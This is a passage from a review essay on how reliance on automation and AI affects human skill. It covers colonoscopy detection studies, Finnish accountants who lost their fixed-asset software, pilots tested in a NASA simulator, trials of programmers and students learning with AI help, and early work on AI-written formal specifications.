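A Japanese study gives some reason to doubt this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital from 2021 to 2023. Half of its examination rooms had AI, so the hospital did colonoscopies both with and without AI throughout, as in Poland. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the hospital introduced AI kept improving in their colonoscopies without it, and the others stayed about the same.

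*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 doctors took part, far more than in Poland or Norway. But the study was done at a single hospital, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. Pedersen and colleagues note that the doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years. There was again no comparison group that never used AI.

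The letter to *Endoscopy* gives a less favourable interpretation of the Japanese results. Doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors from serious growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. Alternatively, patients with more serious disease may have ended up in the rooms without AI, since the researchers matched the two groups on recorded characteristics but did not assign patients at random.

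*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared Polish doctors who had trained with AI to others who had trained without it. Those who trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. This is encouraging for beginners, but the study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily explain the result.

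The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at unaided colonoscopy is weak. One study found a substantial fall in performance, which a change in the patients could partly explain, and two later studies found no decline. None of the three studies followed doctors who used AI for every examination over several years, the group in which a loss of skill would be most likely.

### Proposals for examinations without AI

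Doctors have proposed remedies. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov call for trainees to have regular sessions without AI, formal assessments, and extra teaching on types of growth that are hard to see.

Hospitals and educators took up the issue in 2026, mostly in general terms. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published a curriculum for using AI safely. Dyrda (2026) reported in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. In October, Diaz (2026) reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement.

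There is less agreement about which skills are worth preserving. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a conference where Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills doctors need to retain. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, recalled worrying that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Surgeons later learned to handle many of those complications without opening it, so the old skill mattered less. This is a good reason to let a skill go once doctors can use the new technology to handle its failures, but not in the years before that.

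Searches up to December 2026 found no trial of any of these proposals. Mori told Lenharo that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now" (*Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026).

The Polish study also raises a doubt about the most popular proposal, which is to schedule regular cases without AI. Its doctors already worked without AI about half the time, far more than most hospitals would schedule, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, cases without AI are not enough to prevent it. The doctors might have done even worse if they had used AI every day, but the study had no group that did. It also doesn't describe any regular feedback on the doctors' unaided results, which might be what makes such practice work.

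A proper test would randomly assign doctors to always use AI, use it with scheduled breaks and feedback, or work without it. After a year or more, all the doctors would do a series of examinations without AI. Each group would need about 820 examinations for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, and more to allow for differences between doctors. Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many. A hospital that schedules a few AI-free cases a month therefore could not tell from its own detection rates whether those cases were preserving any doctor's skill.

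## Accountants and airline pilots when automation is withdrawn

The colonoscopy doctors worked without AI for a day at a time and then got it back. An accounting firm in Finland withdrew a software tool for good, and its accountants had to do by hand what the tool had done for years. Airline pilots rarely lose their automation, but researchers have switched it off in a simulator. Pilots have to show regularly that they can fly certain manoeuvres by hand, but nobody had asked the accountants to show that they could manage without the software.

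### Software for fixed assets

In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied accountants at a firm that had almost 1,000 employees and kept the books of other companies. They looked at how the accountants handled fixed assets, such as machines and buildings that a client keeps for years. Accountants depreciate these assets, which means they spread the cost of each one over its life. In Finland, depreciation for a given year can differ between a company's accounts and its tax return.

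Suppose the accounts show €2,000 of depreciation on a machine this year and the tax return shows €2,500. The accountant has to record the €500 difference against the right asset. If nobody does this, the mismatches build up over the years and become hard to trace.

An accountant using the software entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method. The software calculated both amounts, tracked the differences and filled in forms identical to the tax office's. It also prepared answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

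In 2015, managers replaced the software with a general accounting system so that the whole firm would use the same one. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets.

### The missing allocations

The accountants found that they often didn't know how to calculate or report depreciation. The most serious failure involved a task they didn't know existed. The old software had allocated the depreciation differences automatically, and after the change nobody allocated them. Balance sheets stopped matching, and clients and the tax agency began asking why. Two years of allocations were missing.

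This was a failure of specification as well as of accounting. Before the change, the accountants told managers what they wanted from the new system. Managers ignored some requests, but the accountants also didn't know what to ask for. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically," one of them explained. The system's planners left out what they called a "luxury feature" without realising it was the allocation function.

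The accountants' list of what they wanted left out a requirement, like the sorting specification without its permutation clause. They missed it at least partly because software had done the work for so long. This is unusually direct evidence that people who stop doing a task can become worse at specifying it, although it comes from a few people's recollections.

One accountant had done the task by hand before the software arrived and had forgotten parts of it (deskilling), while another had never done it by hand (failure to acquire). Their daily work didn't reveal this difference while the software was running. Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that the next generation of programmers might similarly not understand the foundations of coding well without hands-on experience.

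### Why nobody had noticed

The software hardly ever made mistakes, and neither auditors nor the tax office complained about its reports. The tax office checked only what the accountants and the software produced together, so it had little chance of spotting a loss of skill among the accountants. When the tax office had a question, one accountant pasted in the answer that the software had prepared.

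In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues returned to the firm and found that its managers had been partly aware of the risk. They had made one accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others. But they only encouraged the others to attend and never assessed anyone's skills. One accountant recalled not paying attention during the internal sessions because the software already took the new rules into account. The accountants could also see how the software reached its results, but they rarely looked. When managers dropped the software, the accountant responsible for training left the firm.

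Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe two loops that made the problem worse. In the first, relying on the software made accountants complacent, so they paid less attention to what it was doing, to changes in the rules and to whether the output was right. As a result, their skills declined, the task became harder to do by hand, and the software became more attractive.

In the second loop, managers saw no reason to insist on training, because the software saved time and nothing visibly went wrong. The accountants then had even less reason to pay attention.

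Practice can create the opposite loop. An accountant who does the task attentively gets faster at it, which makes it less of a burden and reduces the need to hand it over.

The loops are a plausible explanation, but the researchers built them from interviews and never tested anyone's skill. Only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss themselves, and all of them worked for one firm. The accountants also had much more manual work after the change, which could have caused some of the errors. The length of exposure is also uncertain. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues put it at over a decade in 2018, but in 2023 they dated the software's use from 2008 to 2015, about seven years.

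### How the accountants recovered

The accountants began by studying the regulations and the software's manual. They could still open old client records in the software, so they copied its forms into spreadsheets and worked out how it had calculated its figures. They could then check their calculations against its past results. They solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals.

Managers sent the accountants to chamber of commerce courses and held workshops on example cases, and this time attendance was compulsory. The firm also hired consultants from the software's maker, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports.

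Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that the accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change, but they don't report which of the methods helped most. The firm also had two advantages that others might lack: correct past results to learn from, and outside experts who still understood the task. There might be no such experts to hire if overseers everywhere let the same skill lapse.

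The accountants' team leader was glad they understood the work again but still thought profits were too small for them to do it all by hand. The firm later tried to automate some repetitive steps while expecting its accountants to understand the whole process.

### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Some airliner systems help control the aircraft, and others help the pilots keep track of the flight. The autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets engine power, and the flight director shows a pilot how to steer when flying by hand. The flight management computer calculates the route and tracks the aircraft's position along it. An alerting system reports faults.

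In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the skills of 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. In the test, they flew into Memphis, where most had never been, with a copilot who followed orders but gave no advice.

Casner and colleagues first tested the pilots' hand control. The pilots followed a programmed route on autopilot, by hand with the flight director, and by hand without it. During arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from 8% of their assigned speeds on autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% by hand without it, but these differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble after abandoning a landing, a busy phase in which they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions. Casner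 and colleagues judged their hand control mostly intact but a little rusty, although only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged where the chart required them to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Three went below the minimum altitude. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

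All but one of the pilots could still tune the radio to a beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. The serious errors came when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

In the last test, the researchers made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings that would have reported it. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing:

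| Faulty instrument | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 strayed from their altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading | 9 |
| All airspeed indicators | 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

The first two faults affected only the pilot's own instruments, and other instruments in the cockpit showed the right values. All five pilots who didn't compare altimeters strayed from their altitude. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

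Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training. They did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may practise only a few familiar failures, and that this doesn't prepare pilots for new ones.

### Forgetting and inattention

The simulator study can't show by itself that automation caused these errors, because it had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Hand control may also have held up better only because the pilots practised it more. Eleven of them at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to stay sharp, but none practised navigating by radio beacons alone.

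An older experiment makes this less likely. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without any flying. According to Casner and colleagues' summary, hand control survived well, but remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations deteriorated significantly, although both kinds of skill had gone unused for the same time. Margondai and colleagues call the aviation research the best-established template for what automation does to skills.

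About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

The researchers suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose the ability to do it themselves, which resembles the accountants' first loop. But some pilots may be less attentive than others with or without automation, and with 16 people the correlations are imprecise. An experiment could assign some pilots to follow the automation closely for a year, then compare their unaided skill with that of other pilots.

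On an ordinary flight, a real copilot would probably have pointed out some of the mistakes, so the simulator error rates don't measure the risk of accidents. Pilots may also be more alert to trouble in a simulator than on a routine flight.

### Navigation, diagnosis and specifications

Judging a specification is more like navigating and diagnosing faults than flying by hand. An overseer has to remember what the system is for, work out what the specification permits, and notice when the two don't match. As with the pilots' navigation, the main danger is failing to think of the next thing to check. Fluency in a notation may be the closest match to flying by hand, but it too depends more on memory and reasoning than on trained movements.

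During the altimeter failure, all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but five didn't look at a second instrument. An overseer makes a roughly similar mistake by feeling uneasy about a specification but not trying a concrete case, such as the empty list.

An overseer usually has more time to think than a pilot close to the ground. But the pilot can check against a published chart and a second altimeter, while an overseer may have only a customer's vague description. The pilot results give reason to expect that an overseer's judgement could fade without practice, but they don't show how fast.

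### Rules on manual flying

Pilots now fly by hand for very little of each flight. *Manual Flight Operations*, from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas, gives an average of less than five minutes of manual flying per flight at three large airlines, based mostly on recorded flight data.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, requires pilots to practise some manual manoeuvres in training. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) lists these recent additions: flying without reliable airspeed readings, recovering from a stall or a bounced landing, and flying departures and arrivals by hand. Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) also lists take-offs and instrument landings with a simulated engine failure.

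Hand-flying practice on ordinary flights is voluntary. The FAA recommends that airlines encourage pilots to occasionally fly entire departures and arrivals, and possibly whole flights, by hand. The captain should decide when this is sensible, given the weather, the traffic, and the crew's tiredness and experience. The FAA advises against setting quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

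The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages manual flying in training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights, but recommends carefully assessing when pilots may do it with passengers aboard. It advises airlines to describe the conditions for manual flying in their manuals and to use flight data to check whether it makes flights less precise. These recommendations are not mandatory. European airlines' policies range from using full automation except at take-off and landing to turning it off whenever possible below a certain height.

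Neither the 2017 American alert nor the European bulletin reports a study in which extra manual flying preserved pilots' skills. The advice against quotas suggests that the right amount of practice is unknown. The FAA has prepared a survey, *SAFO Survey for Training*, to ask airlines how they responded to the 2017 alert and how they maintain manual skills. The survey could show whether airlines followed the advice, but finding out whether it worked would require testing pilots.

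To find out, researchers could give pilots from European airlines with different policies the same unfamiliar simulator exercises. The airlines might differ in other ways, such as whom they hire, so a stronger test would randomly assign pilots within one airline to different amounts of manual flying. It should measure navigation and diagnosis as well as steering, because pilots who turn off the autopilot while the computer still tracks the route get little practice at tracking it themselves.

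Airline pilots may get even less practice at flying by hand. Take-off is one of the few phases they still usually fly manually, and in October 2026 the FAA proposed criteria for an automated take-off system on an Embraer passenger jet (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*).

### Practice, visible loss and outside tests

The accountants and the pilots differ in how much they practised, whether anyone could see a loss of skill before the tool was gone, and whether an outside body required a test:

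| | Accountants' work on fixed assets | Pilots' hand control | Pilots' navigation and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Almost none | A few minutes per flight, plus training | None in beacon navigation alone; some in diagnosing faults |
| Could anyone see the loss while the tool was available? | No | Yes, in simulator checks | Only if the checks included unfamiliar problems |
| Did an outside body require a test of unaided skill? | No, the tax office saw only the reports | Yes | Only in part |

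The skill with the most practice and testing held up best, but this comparison can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of testing. The skills also differ, as the 1971 experiment showed. The accountants had to work without the software every day, while the pilots spent a few hours in a simulator, so we can't directly compare how severe their problems were.

Regular checks did not prevent the pilots' errors in navigation and diagnosis, perhaps partly because pilots know in advance what the checks will test. In its 2022 guidance, the FAA warns that familiar, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It recommends adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control.

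The requirement to practise without reliable airspeed readings came after Casner and colleagues' study. Repeating their airspeed test with pilots who have had this training would show whether it helps. Repeating the altimeter and heading tests would show whether any benefit extends to faults they have not practised.

An overseer who relies on AI to write and check specifications could easily end up in the accountants' position, with little practice and no test of unaided skill. An outside body could provide a test, using faults the overseer hasn't seen. Hospitals that schedule cases for doctors to handle without AI give them unaided practice, but can't choose which conditions the patients have.

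## Programmers and students learning with AI assistance

One of the Finnish accountants never learned to handle depreciation by hand because the software always did it. Failure to learn a skill is easier to study than deskilling because researchers don't have to wait years for the skill to fade. Results from trials with programmers, school students and undergraduates range from clear harm to clear benefit.

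### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. They had to use Trio, which none of them had used before. Trio is a library (a package of ready-made code) for Python programs that do several things at once. The programmers first wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones.

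Every participant had up to 35 minutes, written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It could see their code and would write a complete solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because correct notation is easy to look up.

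The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010), which would put the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. The AI users finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. All 26 of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

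The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on reading code. The programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI users. Some of these errors taught them how Trio works. For example, a programmer who leaves out the keyword "await" gets a warning that part of the program never ran. To fix it, the programmer has to understand which functions need the keyword. The AI users rarely saw such warnings. Having less practice with errors could plausibly explain their lower scores on those questions, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare the types of question and did not vary how many errors people encountered.

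Of the quiz skills, finding errors in code is probably the closest to finding a fault in a specification. But an error in code is often easier to notice because the code fails when someone runs it, and a missing clause in a specification causes no such visible failure.

The experiment took about an hour, so it can't show what happens to someone who uses AI for months. The programmers also had little reason to learn Trio, because they earned a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could. An employee who will need a library again next week might pay more attention. The experiment also didn't include newer AI agents, which can write, run and correct a whole program and leave the person even less to do. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to reduce learning further.

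The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it couldn't measure forgetting. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar comparison of 55 students that added a later quiz. The AI group scored 89% on the coding work, compared with 69% for the other students. The AI group remembered less on the quiz right afterwards, scoring 41% against 53%, and still scored lower on the later quiz. By then, 12 of the 29 AI users could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 others.

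Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs also showed that unaided performance is hard to measure. Among programmers recruited through the first website, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. The researchers then switched to another website and checked screen recordings.

### Six ways of using the assistant

The recordings also showed how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups:

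| What they did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
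| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the other three about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. AI may still have lowered the scores of people who asked for explanations. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the ones who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, in which case they might have scored well above 69% without AI.

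Ability could also explain why the people who kept asking for fixes did worst. They were the slowest group, so they may have been struggling with Trio from the start. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it took longer but made no notable difference to quiz scores. An employer who banned copying and pasting might slow programmers down without helping them learn more.

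### Answers and hints in school mathematics

Randomly assigning people to different versions of a tool avoids some of these problems. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school.

In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and they then sat an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one from the practice period. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The rest had a tutor built on the same model, with instructions to give hints but not the answer. The tutor also had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

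An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average marks without AI and the estimated effect of each tool. Adding them together gives these scores:

| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. The 17% is a relative difference, equal to 5.4 percentage points or about 0.2 standard deviations, so it is much smaller than the gap of 17 percentage points in the Trio experiment.

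Students with the tutor scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice but did no better in the exam. The tutor seems to have prevented the harm without adding any benefit. The experiment can't show which feature was responsible, since the tutor both withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from.

When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. But students did not do much worse in the exam on the kinds of problem it tended to get wrong, so bad answers probably weren't the main cause of the harm. Bastani and colleagues think students used the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. If they are right, a newer model that answers every problem correctly could do as much harm.

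The students didn't notice the effect on their learning. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor believed it had improved their exam performance. An overseer's impression that they have kept their skills may be equally unreliable.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also try less hard after using AI. The researchers recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. A randomly chosen group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where the model had already been given the solutions. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

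| Experiment | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved: comparison group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by asking the AI. The rule removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group. If the AI group had the same share of weak participants, about 44 of its remaining 185 members should also have been excluded. If those 44 solved none of the final problems and everyone else did as well as the comparison group, the AI group would have scored 56%, almost exactly its actual score. The flaw could therefore explain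 nearly the whole gap between the groups.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before any AI help. The gap shrank to six points but remained significant (p = 0.019), while the difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.239). In the reading experiment, both differences were significant. There is fairly good evidence that a few minutes of AI help lowers performance immediately afterwards, but the evidence that people give up more is less consistent.

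It is unclear why people did worse. The comparison group had just solved more problems by hand, so they may have learned more. The AI group may also have been annoyed to lose the help, and had nothing to gain from carrying on. Annoyance would probably pass, but the experiments ended too soon to show whether it did.

The second experiment also shows that comparing people by how they chose to use AI can be misleading. Most of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. This doesn't establish that asking for hints is harmless, because the 37 people who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89%, which suggests that people who used the AI differently may also have differed in skill from the start.

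Like the comparison group, these 37 had practised without AI, and 31 of them never messaged the AI at all, so AI help can't explain why they scored 12 points higher. They were probably more skilled or more motivated, even though the groups had done about equally well on the easy fractions at the start. Differences between people can therefore probably produce a gap as large as the one between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

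### Trials in which AI helped

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Stanford University's November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, is the best overview of this research. Of the 1,686 papers in Stanford's collection, 52 met the review's standard for causal evidence. Many of the others only describe how people use AI, but weak study designs were also common. Among the papers added since the previous review, 201 used random assignment or a substitute for it, and only 32 of those met the standard.

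Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when they have it do their work, though neither use helps consistently. Few of the trials were long, and none shows whether gains persist beyond the short term.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports one of the clearest positive results. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A random half could use AI, and about 70% of those did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students with access averaged 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without AI.

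The model was GPT-4o, as in the Trio experiment, so a better model doesn't explain the opposite result, but the instructions might. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly according to how well they did. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had to finish quickly for a fixed fee. The tests also differed, since remembering facts about gene editing is very different from finding an error in a program. Nobody has run the same task with both sets of instructions, which would show how much the instructions matter.

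Study time could be another part of the explanation. Contractor and Reyes kept it the same for both groups, but students outside an experiment can stop when the work is done. In a trial by Barcaui that Walker and colleagues describe, Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation either with ChatGPT or without AI. The ChatGPT group spent 3.2 hours on it and the others 5.8. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT group scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Some of that difference may have come from studying less.

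Longer classroom trials have also produced gains. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 worked in pairs with a version of Google's Gemini that guides students through problems. For eight weeks, teachers used it in half of their mathematics lessons, set the goals and led class discussions. The students' scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching. Google helped run the trial, and its charity arm helped fund the Stanford review. The result reflects the teachers, pair work and software together.

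Other large trials found little benefit. Oreopoulos and colleagues gave some of 6,997 American middle school students an AI tutor on a mathematics practice site. The tutor slowed their practice, and they did no better overall on a later test. Teaching material that works in one place can fail in another. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) reports that AI-written walkthroughs of what a program does at each step improved beginners' immediate results at a Dutch university, mainly on one kind of loop, but made no significant difference at the University of Toronto.

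### Evidence from everyday use

Experiments rarely last more than a few weeks, so researchers also look for signs of change in records of everyday studying. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses 3.2 million interactions on an American mathematics site to compare written problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which are harder to paste.

After ChatGPT appeared, older students spent less time on written problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of answering written problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A student with a 70% chance of a right answer, for example, would drop to about 64%. The comparison is useful because a general decline in effort or ability should have affected both kinds of problem. But the researchers couldn't see who used AI, and something else could have made written problems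 harder for students in those years.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of heavy AI use in practice tended to improve more slowly, except those who had competed in two leading international contests. AI may harm only those who let it replace their practice, or people who were already improving slowly may have relied on it more.

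Surveys of people's confidence are even weaker evidence. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%, and people became less confident that they could prove the AI's answers to difficult problems were right.

The study can't show a loss of the skill an overseer needs, though its results resemble one. Only 21 to 36 volunteers answered each time, they were not all the same people, and there was no comparison group. Only those who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated their confidence in its answer, so the ratings came from a changing part of a small group. The drop in accuracy from 95% to 48% is between an easy problem and hard ones, not over time.

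Lower confidence might be a good sign if people had learned that AI answers are hard to check. The Turkish students, by contrast, learned less and didn't realise it. Only a test without AI can distinguish these cases.

### Try first, ask for explanations, or delegate

Advice on using AI without losing the chance to learn usually concerns the order of work. A person can attempt a task and then ask for help, ask for explanations along the way, or hand the task over. As Fan points out, researchers have randomly assigned tools and types of feedback, but not how much of the thinking people do themselves. These are the most relevant comparisons with random assignment. Except for HelpCoach, they come from the Stanford review:

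| Comparison | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt first, or get help on demand | 97 graduate students | No significant difference in learning |
| Wait ten minutes for the AI, or use it from the start | 334 university students | Better with the AI from the start |
| Software decides when to allow the AI, or free access | 105 university students | Better with controlled access, but no better than without AI |
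| Tutor that gave hints, or a plain chatbot | About 1,000 school students | Better with hints |
| Answer and explanation at once, or hints first | 199 college students | Better with the answer at once |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or only the solution | 122 school students | Better with the reasoning |
| HelpCoach, which prompts people to ask specific questions, or an ordinary assistant | Adults solving problems | Better memory a week later with prompts |

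There is little evidence that trying a task before using AI helps people learn. In one comparison, students in a data science course wrote hints to help other people debug code. Those who had to write their own hint before seeing the AI's produced better hints but did not learn significantly more. Locking the AI for the first ten minutes did some harm. These results don't rule out a benefit over months, but a manager can't assume that a delay like this will preserve skills.

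Trying first may still reduce automation bias. In another small trial in the review, 42 undergraduates either answered alone before consulting an AI or used it freely. Those who answered first rated the AI as less credible. However, the researchers measured trust, and the doctors who gave up correct diagnoses had also answered first.

The two trials of hints seem to contradict each other. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help made the difference, because teachers had written guidance for the Turkish tutor, while AI generated the hints in the American trial. The timing of the help may also have mattered. The American students received feedback on work they had already submitted, while the Turkish students could ask the plain chatbot for an answer before doing any work. Students may learn more from an answer if they have first tried the problem themselves.

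One trial Fan reviews supports this idea. In it, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and their skills improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. Feedback still has to be concrete enough to use. In another trial, with 329 students, those who got only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than those who got specific directions.

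Asking for explanations has somewhat better support. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes the only comparison in the table designed to change what people ask, and the benefit lasted a week. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students kept their gains if they used AI mainly for explanations, but not if they had it write their essays. However, the students chose their own approach, and only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, mostly had the AI do the work.

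Delegating work to AI seems to be worse for learning than other ways of using it. In the experiments on Trio, essays and fractions, people who delegated did worse on later tests than those who asked for explanations or hints. The fractions experiment shows that some of this gap probably comes from differences between people who choose to delegate and those who don't. But in the Turkish trial, a tool that made delegating easy harmed learning, and it is hard to see how people could learn a procedure they never carry out. Heid's calculus students left routine work to software and still learned to do it themselves, but only after three weeks of practice by hand.

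Delegating may do less harm once a person has the skill. Contractor and Reyes mention a trial by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted with an AI assistant and later worked without it. Only the senior lawyers' unaided work improved. An experienced lawyer can learn from comparing the AI's draft with what they would have written, while a junior lawyer has less to compare it with. If the same is true of specifications, people who have never written one alone have the most to lose from having an AI draft them.

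## Software and mathematics: people state the goal, AI does the rest

AI already drafts specifications as well as programs and proofs. In some recent projects, people wrote only one line of the formal work, or none. Whether this is safe depends on how people can tell that the AI's specification means what it should.

### AI-written specifications in software

In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) removed the specifications and the hints that the proof checker needs from 110 short Dafny programs, then asked AI models to write the missing parts. The models were given each program's code, an English comment on its purpose and some tests. When the checker rejected an attempt, the models received its error messages and tried again. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together succeeded on 50.9% of the programs at the first attempt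 and on 98.2% (108 of 110) within eight rounds of repair.

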